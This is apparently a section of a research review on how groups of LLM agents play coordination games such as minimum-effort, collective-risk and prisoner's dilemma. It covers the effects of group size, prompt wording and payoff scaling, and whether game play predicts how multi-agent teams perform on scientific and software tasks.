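None of these studies reports how the lowest effort in a minimum-effort game changes as groups of agents grow from pairs to the size of the 1990 groups, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested this. The original design would suit such a test well, with agents choosing efforts from 1 to 7 for ten rounds under the same payoffs as the students. They would exchange no messages and learn only the lowest choice after each round, so the history would be equally long at every group size.

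This limited feedback also makes it possible to vary the actual and stated group sizes separately.

| | Prompt states 2 players | Prompt states 16 players |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff depends on 2 players** | An ordinary pair | A pair whose members expect a large group |
| **Payoff depends on 16 players** | A large group whose members each expect one partner | An ordinary large group |

An agent could not detect the false group size from the results. If it chose 7 and the announced minimum was 3, either its only partner or one of fifteen others could have chosen 3. Experimental economists generally avoid deceiving human participants, so this part of the design is easier to carry out with agents.

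The first round would show the effect of the stated number alone, because the agents would not yet have any results to respond to. If agents told there were 16 players chose lower efforts than agents told there were two, the stated number would have made them more cautious. If efforts started at the same level but later fell only in the groups that actually had 16 players, the agents would resemble humans, whose groups of different sizes usually started alike and then diverged.

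Both sets of groups might instead choose 7 throughout. To check that such agents were responding to the payoffs, researchers could raise the charge for each unit of effort from 0.1 to 0.3. An extra unit would then cost more than the 0.2 it could return, so 1 would be the best choice whatever the others did. If an agent still chose 7, trust in the group could not explain it. Researchers could also remove the charge, as Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil did, to see whether agents that chose low effort had understood that 7 was the best outcome for everyone.

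Randomly rematched pairs would help separate the effect of group size from the influence fixed partners have on each other. Groups of three and six would cover the range where most of the human decline occurred. Groups of 64 would test the effect of rare mistakes.

Experiments should test both groups of copies of one model and groups of different models at each size, since the mixed groups are closer to the human groups. Using the same models at every size, or drawing them at random in the same proportions, would prevent a change in the mix from being mistaken for an effect of size.

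The main result should be the group's minimum in each round. Researchers could compare the fifth-round minimum with the human results Weber collected. Each group counts as one observation, however many agents it contains, because its members respond to one another. With 32 groups in each condition, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 90% success rate in pairs and a 60% rate in large groups. At that sample size, the four combinations in the table would require 11,520 choices per model, compared with the roughly 216,000 model calls that Ilami and Heydari made for their six games.

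## Whether the agents respond to incentives or to the wording

An agent may choose the highest effort in every round because it judges that the others will probably do the same, because it cooperates out of habit, because it is repeating what it has read about a famous game, or because it is following a hint in the prompt. All four explanations predict the same choices until someone changes the experiment. The table shows what each predicts for an agent that starts with high effort.

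| Reason for high effort | Effort becomes too costly to pay off | Partners choose low effort | The game and its choices get new names | The hint disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing the risks | Effort falls | Effort falls | No change | Effort may fall |
| Cooperative habit | No change | Little change | Effort may fall if certain words trigger the habit | No change |
| Recalling a known game | No change while the game is recognizable | Depends on what the agent recalls | Effort may change | No change |
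| Following a hint | No change | No change | No change | Effort falls |

Recall of the literature could raise or lower an agent's effort in a minimum-effort game, because the literature describes the highest effort as the best outcome but also reports that large groups end up at the lowest.

### Hints in the minimum-effort prompt

In their standard prompt, Kumar and colleagues name the game and tell agents, "The best outcome for everyone is if all players choose 10". The stag-hunt prompts used by Ilami and Heydari, by Madmoun and Lahlou, and in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* also name the game, so an agent could draw on anything it learned about stag hunts in training.

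Kumar and colleagues tested a second wording of their prompts in all six games. In the minimum-effort game, the second wording leaves out the game's title and the sentence about the best outcome. Over 25,925 simulations, play under the standard wording was 0.007 further from the best outcome, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.014. They conclude that the wording made no difference.

This is some evidence that the hint did not have a large effect. If the hint had raised effort by one unit and the other five games had not changed, the pooled estimate would have been about −0.017, which is outside the interval. But the wording changed in every game, so opposite effects could have canceled out. The second version also contains a milder hint, since it describes the challenge as coordinating on a high effort level.

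As printed, the two versions of the minimum-effort and public goods games also differ in the number of players, so the test changed more than the wording.

The small models that chose almost the maximum effort also contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round in the collective-risk game, where one token each would have been enough. They seem to choose high numbers whatever the game. Larger models contributed 1.0 to 2.1 tokens in the collective-risk game, so they did distinguish between the games, but they may have done so either by working out the payoffs or by recognizing each game from its description.

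### Changing the stakes

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* separates these explanations by changing the payoffs while keeping the game the same. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total at least 120 units, they keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they all lose everything with a stated probability. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player.

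At a 90% risk, this is a coordination game. If the other five each contribute 20, a player who does the same keeps 20, while one who contributes nothing can expect 4. If nobody else contributes, a player cannot reach the target alone and does best to contribute nothing. At a 10% risk, a player who contributes nothing can expect 36, so contributing 20 is worse for both the individual and the group. When there is no risk, every contribution is wasted.

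The researchers tested five commercial models, each in groups of six copies, with ten games at each of 11 levels of risk. The original prompt calls the pool a "climate account", says the group "must" reach the target, and mentions an equal split twice, but does not state the player's goal. Another version uses neutral words and adds that only the player's own final cash payoff matters. The table gives the average contribution per player.

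| Model | Original prompt, no risk | Original prompt, average of 10% and 90% risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

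Under the original prompt, every model except Grok contributed about the same amount at every risk level above zero. Human groups playing by the same rules reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

A very cautious player might prefer a guaranteed 20 units to a 90% chance of 40, which could explain contributions at low risk. But four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero. Neither caution nor concern for the group can explain that, because the contributions benefited nobody.

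Removing the two mentions of an equal split did not reduce any model's contributions. Qwen's rose from 18.4 to 34.7, so the mentions seem to have lowered its contributions. Neutral wording alone made little difference at zero risk. Stating the goal cut most of the wasted contributions, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at 10% risk and an equal share at 90%. The researchers tried only one statement of the goal, so they cannot tell whether agents responded to having a clear goal or to being told to care only about themselves.

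Kumar and colleagues' standard prompt for the minimum-effort game does not state a goal either, so high effort under that prompt may show what a model does by default.

Misunderstanding the payoffs does not fully explain the agents' contributions. In separate calls, the researchers asked whether contributing an equal share and reaching the target had a higher average payoff than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions barely changed.

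### Why copies playing copies cannot settle the question

Gemini's agents contributed exactly 2 units in almost every round. At 90% risk, a group that does this gets the best possible result, but so would six copies of a program that always outputs "2", so the result doesn't show that the agents were responding to the incentives. The same is true of the all-Claude groups in the weakest-link game, where every agent chose 5 every time. Since no agent in those groups met a partner who chose differently, the results don't show how it would respond to one.

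*Cooperation Without Adaptation* therefore placed each model with five scripted partners. In some games the partners never contributed, so the group could not reach the target. In others they each contributed 4 units every round, so the group reached it without the model's help. In both cases the best response was to contribute nothing, and no model consistently did so. Across four kinds of partner, the models played perfectly in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best total contribution was an equal share.

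An agent that doesn't know its partners are scripted may sensibly contribute at first to see how they respond. Contributions that can no longer affect the result are a clearer test of whether it responds to incentives. Claude, Gemini and GPT contributed at most 1.1 such units per game, while Qwen contributed 8 to 12 and Grok 11 to 16. The prompt did not show the running total, so some of this waste may come from addition errors.

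The models other than Grok responded to their partners much more than to the risk. When partners contributed fixed amounts, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in these models' contributions. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. For an agent that always gave the best response, risk would have explained half of the variation.

In mixed groups, Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth, whether or not the group still needed the money. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Claude and Grok agents contributed more than they needed to, so their groups could still reach the target without Qwen's last contribution.

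The researchers then simulated users copying the models that earned more. In a population of six agents, Qwen spread because it contributed less than its partners, even though this made groups fail more often. In a population of 30, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. The same fixed behavior can therefore succeed or fail depending on the other players.

In the weakest-link game, mixed groups provide better evidence than the perfect record of the all-Claude groups. A lone Claude agent with four GPT partners lowered its effort to near theirs, which an agent that always chose 5 would not have done. Claude therefore responded to its partners, but this result doesn't show whether it would also respond to a change in the cost of effort.

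### A fixed depth of reasoning

Agents might instead reason about one another to a fixed depth. Teo (2026) tests this idea in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In level-*k* theory, a level-0 player chooses without strategy, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on.

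In one of Teo's two games, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins the prize. If level-0 players average 50, level 1 chooses about 33 and level 2 about 22. Larger models generally chose lower numbers, but the largest was an exception, choosing 44.44 almost every time, however much randomness the researcher allowed.

The other game is a ten-round public goods game in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But it almost never cut its contribution in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of play that suits the type of game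 and hold it, instead of working out what to do in each round.

If agents in a minimum-effort game held their first choice in this way, they could avoid the collapse in effort seen in human groups without trusting one another more than people do. In Crawford's model, effort collapses because people keep adjusting to the last minimum and some of them overshoot.

But the evidence for fixed play is limited. Agents that revise their expectations could also contribute steadily if those expectations are confirmed, which is likely when they play with copies of themselves. When Teo told the largest model what others contributed on average, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in that average, much like people who cooperate conditionally. Agents in the stag hunts with lying partners also changed their choices after the first betrayal.

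Larger or newer models may also behave differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that the newest Google models cooperated until their partners could no longer punish them, then defected. Anthropic's most advanced models still cooperated 57% of the time in final rounds. But in the collective-risk game, Qwen's missed payments show that a drop in the last round is not always a response to incentives.

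### Disguised games

Lorè and Heydari reported in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (2024) that the relative influence of a game's structure and the story around it differs between models. Newer experiments change a game's surface features in steps to find which ones matter.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* did this for the prisoner's dilemma. The original prompt names the game and states that mutual defection is the equilibrium. The researchers first removed that statement, then removed the game's name and story, then changed the payoffs without changing the incentives. Finally, they replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The table shows how often the first player cooperated when copies of a model played each other.

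| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Game not named, neutral task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs also rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Neutral labels | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

For the three larger models, the labels accounted for most of the difference. In six other dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, these models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. The small model's defection depended more on the game's familiar presentation, since it cooperated much more when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task.

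The researchers also examined which choice Llama-3-8B favored at each layer. When the choices were labeled "Cooperate" and "Defect", the model shifted strongly toward cooperation in the late layers, and the last layer partly reversed this. The late shift disappeared when the labels were "Circle" and "Square".

These results may not carry over directly to a minimum-effort game, where the choices are numbers. "Stag" and "hare" carry less moral weight than "cooperate" and "defect". But "effort" sounds praiseworthy, and researchers could easily test its effect by replacing it with a neutral word.

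A stronger test changes the payoffs so that the well-known behaviour no longer earns the most points. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran this test on twelve fairly small open-weight models. In an ultimatum game, one player offers a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but in the altered version it gave the responder 40 points. The responder should then reject any offer below 40.

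Qwen3-32B, the only model in the set trained to reason, was also the only one to put its threshold in the right place. It began rejecting offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37. That threshold is close to the one people usually use in the ordinary game, so the model may have been reproducing a memorized result. Another model accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejection was worth 40.

Bin Tareaf found a similar sign of recall in a repeated prisoner's dilemma altered so that cooperation was always the better choice. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, which is when people often defect in the ordinary version. Models' answers about whether they recognized a game did not predict how they played it, so researchers cannot rule out recall by asking.

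Changes with no bearing on the game sometimes affected the agents' behavior too. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. But such changes had a clear effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes in what the agents were told or how they were set up. The agents therefore responded mostly to changes in substance, such as an instruction to act selfishly.

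Even the units in which payoffs are stated can affect how agents play. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied all the penalties in a prisoner's dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged if agents care only about the penalties. Cooperation still changed substantially in the five commercial models they tested, often in opposite directions. An agent might therefore play the 1990 minimum-effort game differently with payoffs of 0.70 and 1.30 than with 70 and 130.

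### People respond to wording too

Han and colleagues cite experiments in which people, too, reversed their choices when the same problem was described differently, and others in which the size of the stakes changed how much people cooperated. These effects are usually modest, but they make it unfair to expect agents to ignore wording completely.

In a coordination game, responding to wording can also be sensible. If every player reads that 10 is the best outcome for everyone, each has more reason to expect the others to choose 10. A shared hint can reduce strategic uncertainty in this way even if it adds no information about the payoffs. Some human groups in the bank-run experiment similarly coordinated on random forecasts, and groups that grew slowly relied on a precedent that newcomers had seen. Agents that choose high effort after a hint may therefore be weighing the risks, but we can't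 infer from this what they would do without the hint.

This reply does not apply to contributions made at zero risk or after the result is certain, since no belief about other players makes those worthwhile. It also does not explain why changing the payoffs had so little effect on several models. When Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil made effort free, most people immediately chose 7, but their effort collapsed when they were charged for it again. Kumar and colleagues also varied some payoffs, but their regression does not estimate the effects, so we don't know whether the agents' effort responds to its cost in the same way.

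## Whether game results carry over to working groups of agents

Researchers use these games to support two claims. One is that agents can stand in for human participants, and the other is that a model's play predicts how well teams of its agents will do real work. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, agents that always choose the highest effort would be poor substitutes for the students in the 1990 experiments, but they might still work well together.

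### Agents as substitutes for people

Evidence on the first claim comes mostly from other games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews fifteen studies that compared language models with people. The table shows the main differences.

| Game | How the models differed from people |
|---|---|
| Dividing money | Offered more equal splits and rejected fewer unfair ones |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Usually cooperated more (65% against 37% in one study) |
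| Battle of the Sexes | Coordinated less well |
| Guessing two thirds of the average | Chose numbers closer to the equilibrium |
| Simulated market | Behaved less differently from one another |

These differences don't all go in the same direction, although Teo calls their direction strikingly consistent. Cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma moves away from equilibrium, while guessing a low number moves toward it. Models also differ from one another. In one of the studies, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, while Llama 3 cooperated less.

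The evidence is also thin. Teo took many details from abstracts, which rarely gave the size of a difference. None of the studies used a minimum-effort game, and two had no human participants, including the only one listed with a stag hunt.

Teo proposes that people's choices combine a game's textbook solution with a correction for their limited ability to calculate, while models simply retrieve the textbook solution to any well-known game. The 65% cooperation rate counts against this, because the textbook solution there is to defect. The theory also makes no definite prediction for a minimum-effort game, because such a game has many equilibria.

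### Similar averages, different individuals

Even when agents match people on average, they may vary less. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated with agents a large human experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors in a network. They tested nine models and studied the one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4. Cooperation among its agents fell early and then leveled off, as it had among people. But in three of the four network conditions, the agents' individual cooperation rates varied less than half as much as people's. The agents also responded differently than people did to what their neighbors had done.

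The spread of efforts matters in a minimum-effort game because the result depends on the lowest effort. In the first round of the 1990 experiment, people's efforts averaged 5.2 with a standard deviation of about 1.5. If efforts are normally distributed, the lowest of 15 should be about 2.6. With the same average but a standard deviation of 0.6, it would be about 4.2. A group of agents with the same average effort as people but less variation could therefore avoid much of the coordination problem that people have.

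Adding variation to agents' choices does not make them decide as people do. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with random players, some measures moved closer to the human data, but the agents still responded to their neighbors differently from people. Teo found that raising the temperature made Qwen models' choices more varied but did not reproduce the reasoning behind people's choices.

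### Port of Mars

One study tried to reproduce a human experiment that used Port of Mars, a game about shared resources. Five players live in a settlement whose "system health" starts at 100 and falls by 25 each round. Random events can lower it further. Each player normally has ten blocks of time per round and can use each block either to restore one point of health or to pursue personal goals that earn points. An average of five blocks per player used on health makes up for the regular loss. Everyone loses if health reaches zero; otherwise, the player with the most points wins.

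Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024), in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, ran the game online with students, and 15 of 41 groups survived. The count was 11 of 33 without the eight games in which a program took over for a player who had dropped out. Surviving groups sent about 10% more chat per round than the others.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) replaced the students with agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024. The settlement survived in 81% of games, compared with 37% for people. Without planning meetings, the agents' survival rate fell to 71%, so the meetings explain only part of the gap.

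The researchers also do not seem to have given the agents unusually generous characters. Both studies described players' concern for others as an angle, where 0° means caring only about oneself and 45° means caring equally about oneself and others. The agents' prompts assigned angles that averaged 18°, while the students' survey answers averaged about 30°. An assigned angle is not the same as a measured one, but the agents survived more often despite instructions to be more selfish than the students were. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that the model may have a cooperative tendency that such prompts cannot fully override.

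The agents matched people better on some measures than on others. In an earlier card-game version, a survey had sorted players into four cultural outlooks. Each agent's prompt included a sentence describing one of these outlooks. The outlooks ranked in the same order for agents as for people in how often players claimed cards that earned them points at the settlement's expense. But people with different outlooks invested similar amounts in system health, while agents described as community-minded invested about twice as much as those described as individualists.

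Slumbers and colleagues describe four validity checks but ran only two. They did not test whether readers could tell the agents' messages from people's, or whether readers could work out an agent's assigned character from what it wrote.

### Four teams writing a scientific report

Kumar and colleagues tested the second claim, that models' play in the games predicts how they work in groups, by giving the models from their games a scientific task. A data team described a dataset, a modeling team built a predictive model, an evaluation team tested it, and a writing team produced a report. Each team had two or three agents, all running on the same model. The datasets covered ecology, faults in industrial sensors, medical biomarkers and the mapping of natural resources. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew which findings a correct report should contain.

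The teams passed files to one another and could send messages, request extra work or ask a team to start again. They shared a budget of $0.50 to $10, which every use of the model reduced. According to the prompt, the project would fail if the money ran out before the report was complete.

Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded each report on three measures:

- **Accuracy:** whether the report identified the true patterns in the data.
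- **Quality:** whether it used sound methods, gave specific results and drew on the other teams' work.
- **Completeness:** how many of seven required sections had real content.

On a sample of 50 reports, the first model's grades differed from human experts' grades by an average of 0.7 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. A second model's grades correlated strongly with the first's for quality (0.88) and completeness (0.83), but less strongly for accuracy (0.59).

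### Which games predicted better reports

Kumar and colleagues report two versions of their analysis, one covering 34 models in the main text and one covering all 41 in an appendix. Both adjust for model size, instruction-following, general knowledge, whether the model is a "thinking" version, and the conditions of the task. The appendix version also adjusts for mathematical ability. Each cell below gives the estimate from 34 models, then the one from 41. Each estimate is the change in a report's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a model's behavior in the game is one standard deviation higher. An asterisk means the 95% interval includes zero.

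| Behavior in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in the minimum-effort game | +0.048 / +0.019 | +0.091 / −0.039 | +0.150 / −0.096 |
| Units withdrawn in the O-ring game | −0.008 / −0.023 | −0.146 / −0.162 | −0.216 / −0.232 |
| Tokens taken from the common pool | −0.022* / −0.065 | +0.827 / +0.651 | +0.748 / +0.043* |
| Tokens taken when others can punish | −0.006* / +0.020 | −0.632 / −0.520 | −0.578 / +0.311 |
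| Tokens given to the group's public good | −0.041 / −0.052 | +0.321 / +0.151 | +0.001* / −0.268 |
| Contributions in the collective-risk game | 0.000* / +0.002 | +0.012 / +0.013 | −0.004* / −0.023 |

According to the main text, high effort in the minimum-effort game predicts higher accuracy, quality and completeness. In the fuller analysis, it predicts higher accuracy but lower quality and completeness. In a further check that estimated game behavior separately from report scores, the link remained positive for accuracy and negative for quality, but was no longer clear for completeness.

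The effect on accuracy is also small. An increase of 0.019 is less than a tenth of a point on the grader's five-point scale. Suppose two models differ only in effort, by one standard deviation. Given the variation the analysis leaves unexplained, the higher-effort model would have the more accurate reports in only about 59% of comparisons under the same conditions.

The O-ring result is more consistent, but harder to interpret. In this game, ten players in two teams withdraw between 0 and 10 units each from a shared pool of 200. Withdrawals pay for the quality of a player's work, and each team's output is

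output = 1,000 × (share of the pool left) × (product of its five members' qualities)

where quality is the number of units withdrawn divided by 10. If both teams produce at least 50, every player receives 20, minus the units that player withdrew. If everyone withdraws 6, each team produces about 54 and each player earns 14. If one player withdraws 5 instead, that player's team produces only about 46 and nobody receives the reward. If nobody withdraws anything, everyone earns 0 and no player can gain by withdrawing alone. The O-ring game is therefore a coordination game too.

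Withdrawing more is useful up to 6 units and wasteful beyond that. The negative estimates in the table could mean that models that waste resources write worse reports. In this game, a player who withdraws nothing contributes nothing, but Kumar and colleagues sometimes describe the result as if "withdrawing" meant pulling out of the team's work.

The other games do not show that cooperative models generally do better work. Models that gave more to the public good wrote less accurate reports. The two common-pool games have large, opposite estimates for quality, but these are probably not separate effects. A model that takes a lot in one version is likely to take a lot in the other, so the estimates partly cancel. In the fuller analysis, taking more was associated with better work, since a model that took one standard deviation more in both versions would score 0.13 higher for quality.

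The shared budget may not have tested restraint much. At the prices the researchers charged, a model with typical token use would have spent about 15 cents per report, well below the smallest budget of 50 cents. Only two of the 41 models averaged more than 50 cents. This fits the finding that larger budgets made no clear difference to any of the three scores.

Adding a third agent to each team, for a total of twelve instead of eight, slightly improved accuracy and quality but lowered completeness by 0.046. The behavior of small human groups did not reliably predict that of large ones, so these results may not extend to workflows with hundreds of agents.

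### From a set of models to one group

The analysis compares models. It includes 3,473 combinations of model and conditions, but each model has only one score per game, so there are only 41 minimum-effort scores to compare. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe the links as predictive, not causal. Some other ability that the benchmarks they adjusted for don't fully measure, such as keeping track of a long task, could improve both play and reports.

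A link across models does not show that a particular group would write better reports if its agents chose higher effort in the game. The study came closer to testing this with theory-of-mind prompts, which had improved play in the games. The prompts had no clear effect on the accuracy or quality of reports and raised completeness by only 0.023, so improving how a model plays need not make its reports much better.

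The link also can't show why a particular report failed. A low accuracy score could come from a bad model, a misread file or a writer who ignored good results. The teams' discussions help little, because models that played more cooperatively did not use significantly more cooperative language. The results don't cover mixed teams either, since every team in a run used the same model.

A link between game scores and group work can be useful to a developer choosing between models, even if nobody knows its cause. Kumar and colleagues propose the games as a quick screening test, since running all six once takes about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific task. The developer would still need to know how well the scores predict the work of models outside the original sample. They would also have to keep the prompt the same, since wording can change how some models play.

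### A pipeline with one faulty part

Software development differs from a minimum-effort game in several ways, but it seems to resemble one in that a single faulty part can spoil the product. For example, one agent might write a specification, another the code, while a third tests it and a fourth prepares the release. If the code deletes customers' data, even an excellent specification is of little use.

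| | Minimum-effort game | Software pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| **Roles** | Everyone makes the same kind of choice | Agents do different jobs, and some mistakes matter more than others |
| **Order of work** | Everyone chooses at once | Later agents can read earlier work |
| **Checking** | A low choice counts immediately | A tester can find a fault before release |
| **Repair** | Nobody can change a choice after the round | An agent can fix or redo its part |
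| **Replacement** | A weak member stays in the group | The operator can use another model |
| **Cost of effort** | Each player pays for their own | The operator usually pays for everyone |

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six systems, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and measured how much performance fell. It fell by 23.7% in systems where agents passed work down a line, by 10.5% where they communicated as equals, and by 5.5% where an agent higher up could compare several answers. The drop was largest for code, at 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation. In two of the more vulnerable systems, telling agents to challenge one another's work and adding an inspector together recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. The models are old, so the exact figures are dated, but the variation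 shows that the harm from a faulty agent depends heavily on how the work is organized.

The timing of checks also matters. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 errors in the first stage of a four-agent financial analysis. GPT-4o could detect 72.0% of them at that stage but only 50.9% by the last, after false figures had passed into calculations and then into written conclusions. When the work was checked only at the end, 58.4% of the errors survived, compared with 16.2% when the same checking tools were used at every handoff.

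These experiments show how errors spread, which is different from coordination failure. Like the occasional slips described earlier, independent faults make larger pipelines more fragile even if every agent does its best. If a product needs ten parts that each work 95% of the time, using checks and repairs to raise each part's reliability to 99% raises the product's reliability from 60% to 90%. For a pipeline to be a minimum-effort game, careful work must also have a downside for the agent that is outweighed only when the others are careful too.

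In many pipelines, the agent bears no such cost, because the operator pays for the tokens and the agent is instructed to do the job well. The closest human comparison is then the version of the 1990 experiment without a charge for effort, in which almost everyone soon chose 7. Extra effort might count against an agent if it had its own token allowance, or if its score depended on finishing quickly. When all the agents share one budget, as in the scientific task, extra work by one leaves less for the others, which makes the problem more like a common-pool game.

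### Features that help people coordinate

Devetag and Ortmann argue that coordination failure is probably the exception outside the laboratory because real settings often let people talk, watch one another and learn from repeated contact. Agent workflows can have these features too.

But agents do not always use these features, or benefit from them as people do. In the scientific task, teams mostly interacted by reading and writing files and rarely sent messages or requested work. In the games, messages helped agents hunt stag but barely helped GPT-5.2 groups in the weakest-link game. The option to punish did not protect the common pool.

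People remember how their group has behaved, but an agent usually starts a new task with only the history its operator provides. This can prevent a group of agents from building on past success, but it could also help. Weber's growing groups stayed coordinated only when newcomers had seen the group's record, which an operator can easily put in every agent's prompt. The operator can also leave out a history of failure, which people could not simply forget.

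Devetag and Ortmann's argument is therefore more plausible for workflows with checking, repair and a useful shared history than for agents that can only send messages. Researchers could test it directly by giving each agent in a pipeline its own cost for careful work and varying what it knows about how reliable the others are. If agents became less careful when they expected poor work from others, and more careful when they could see good work, the pipeline would have the same coordination problem as the game.
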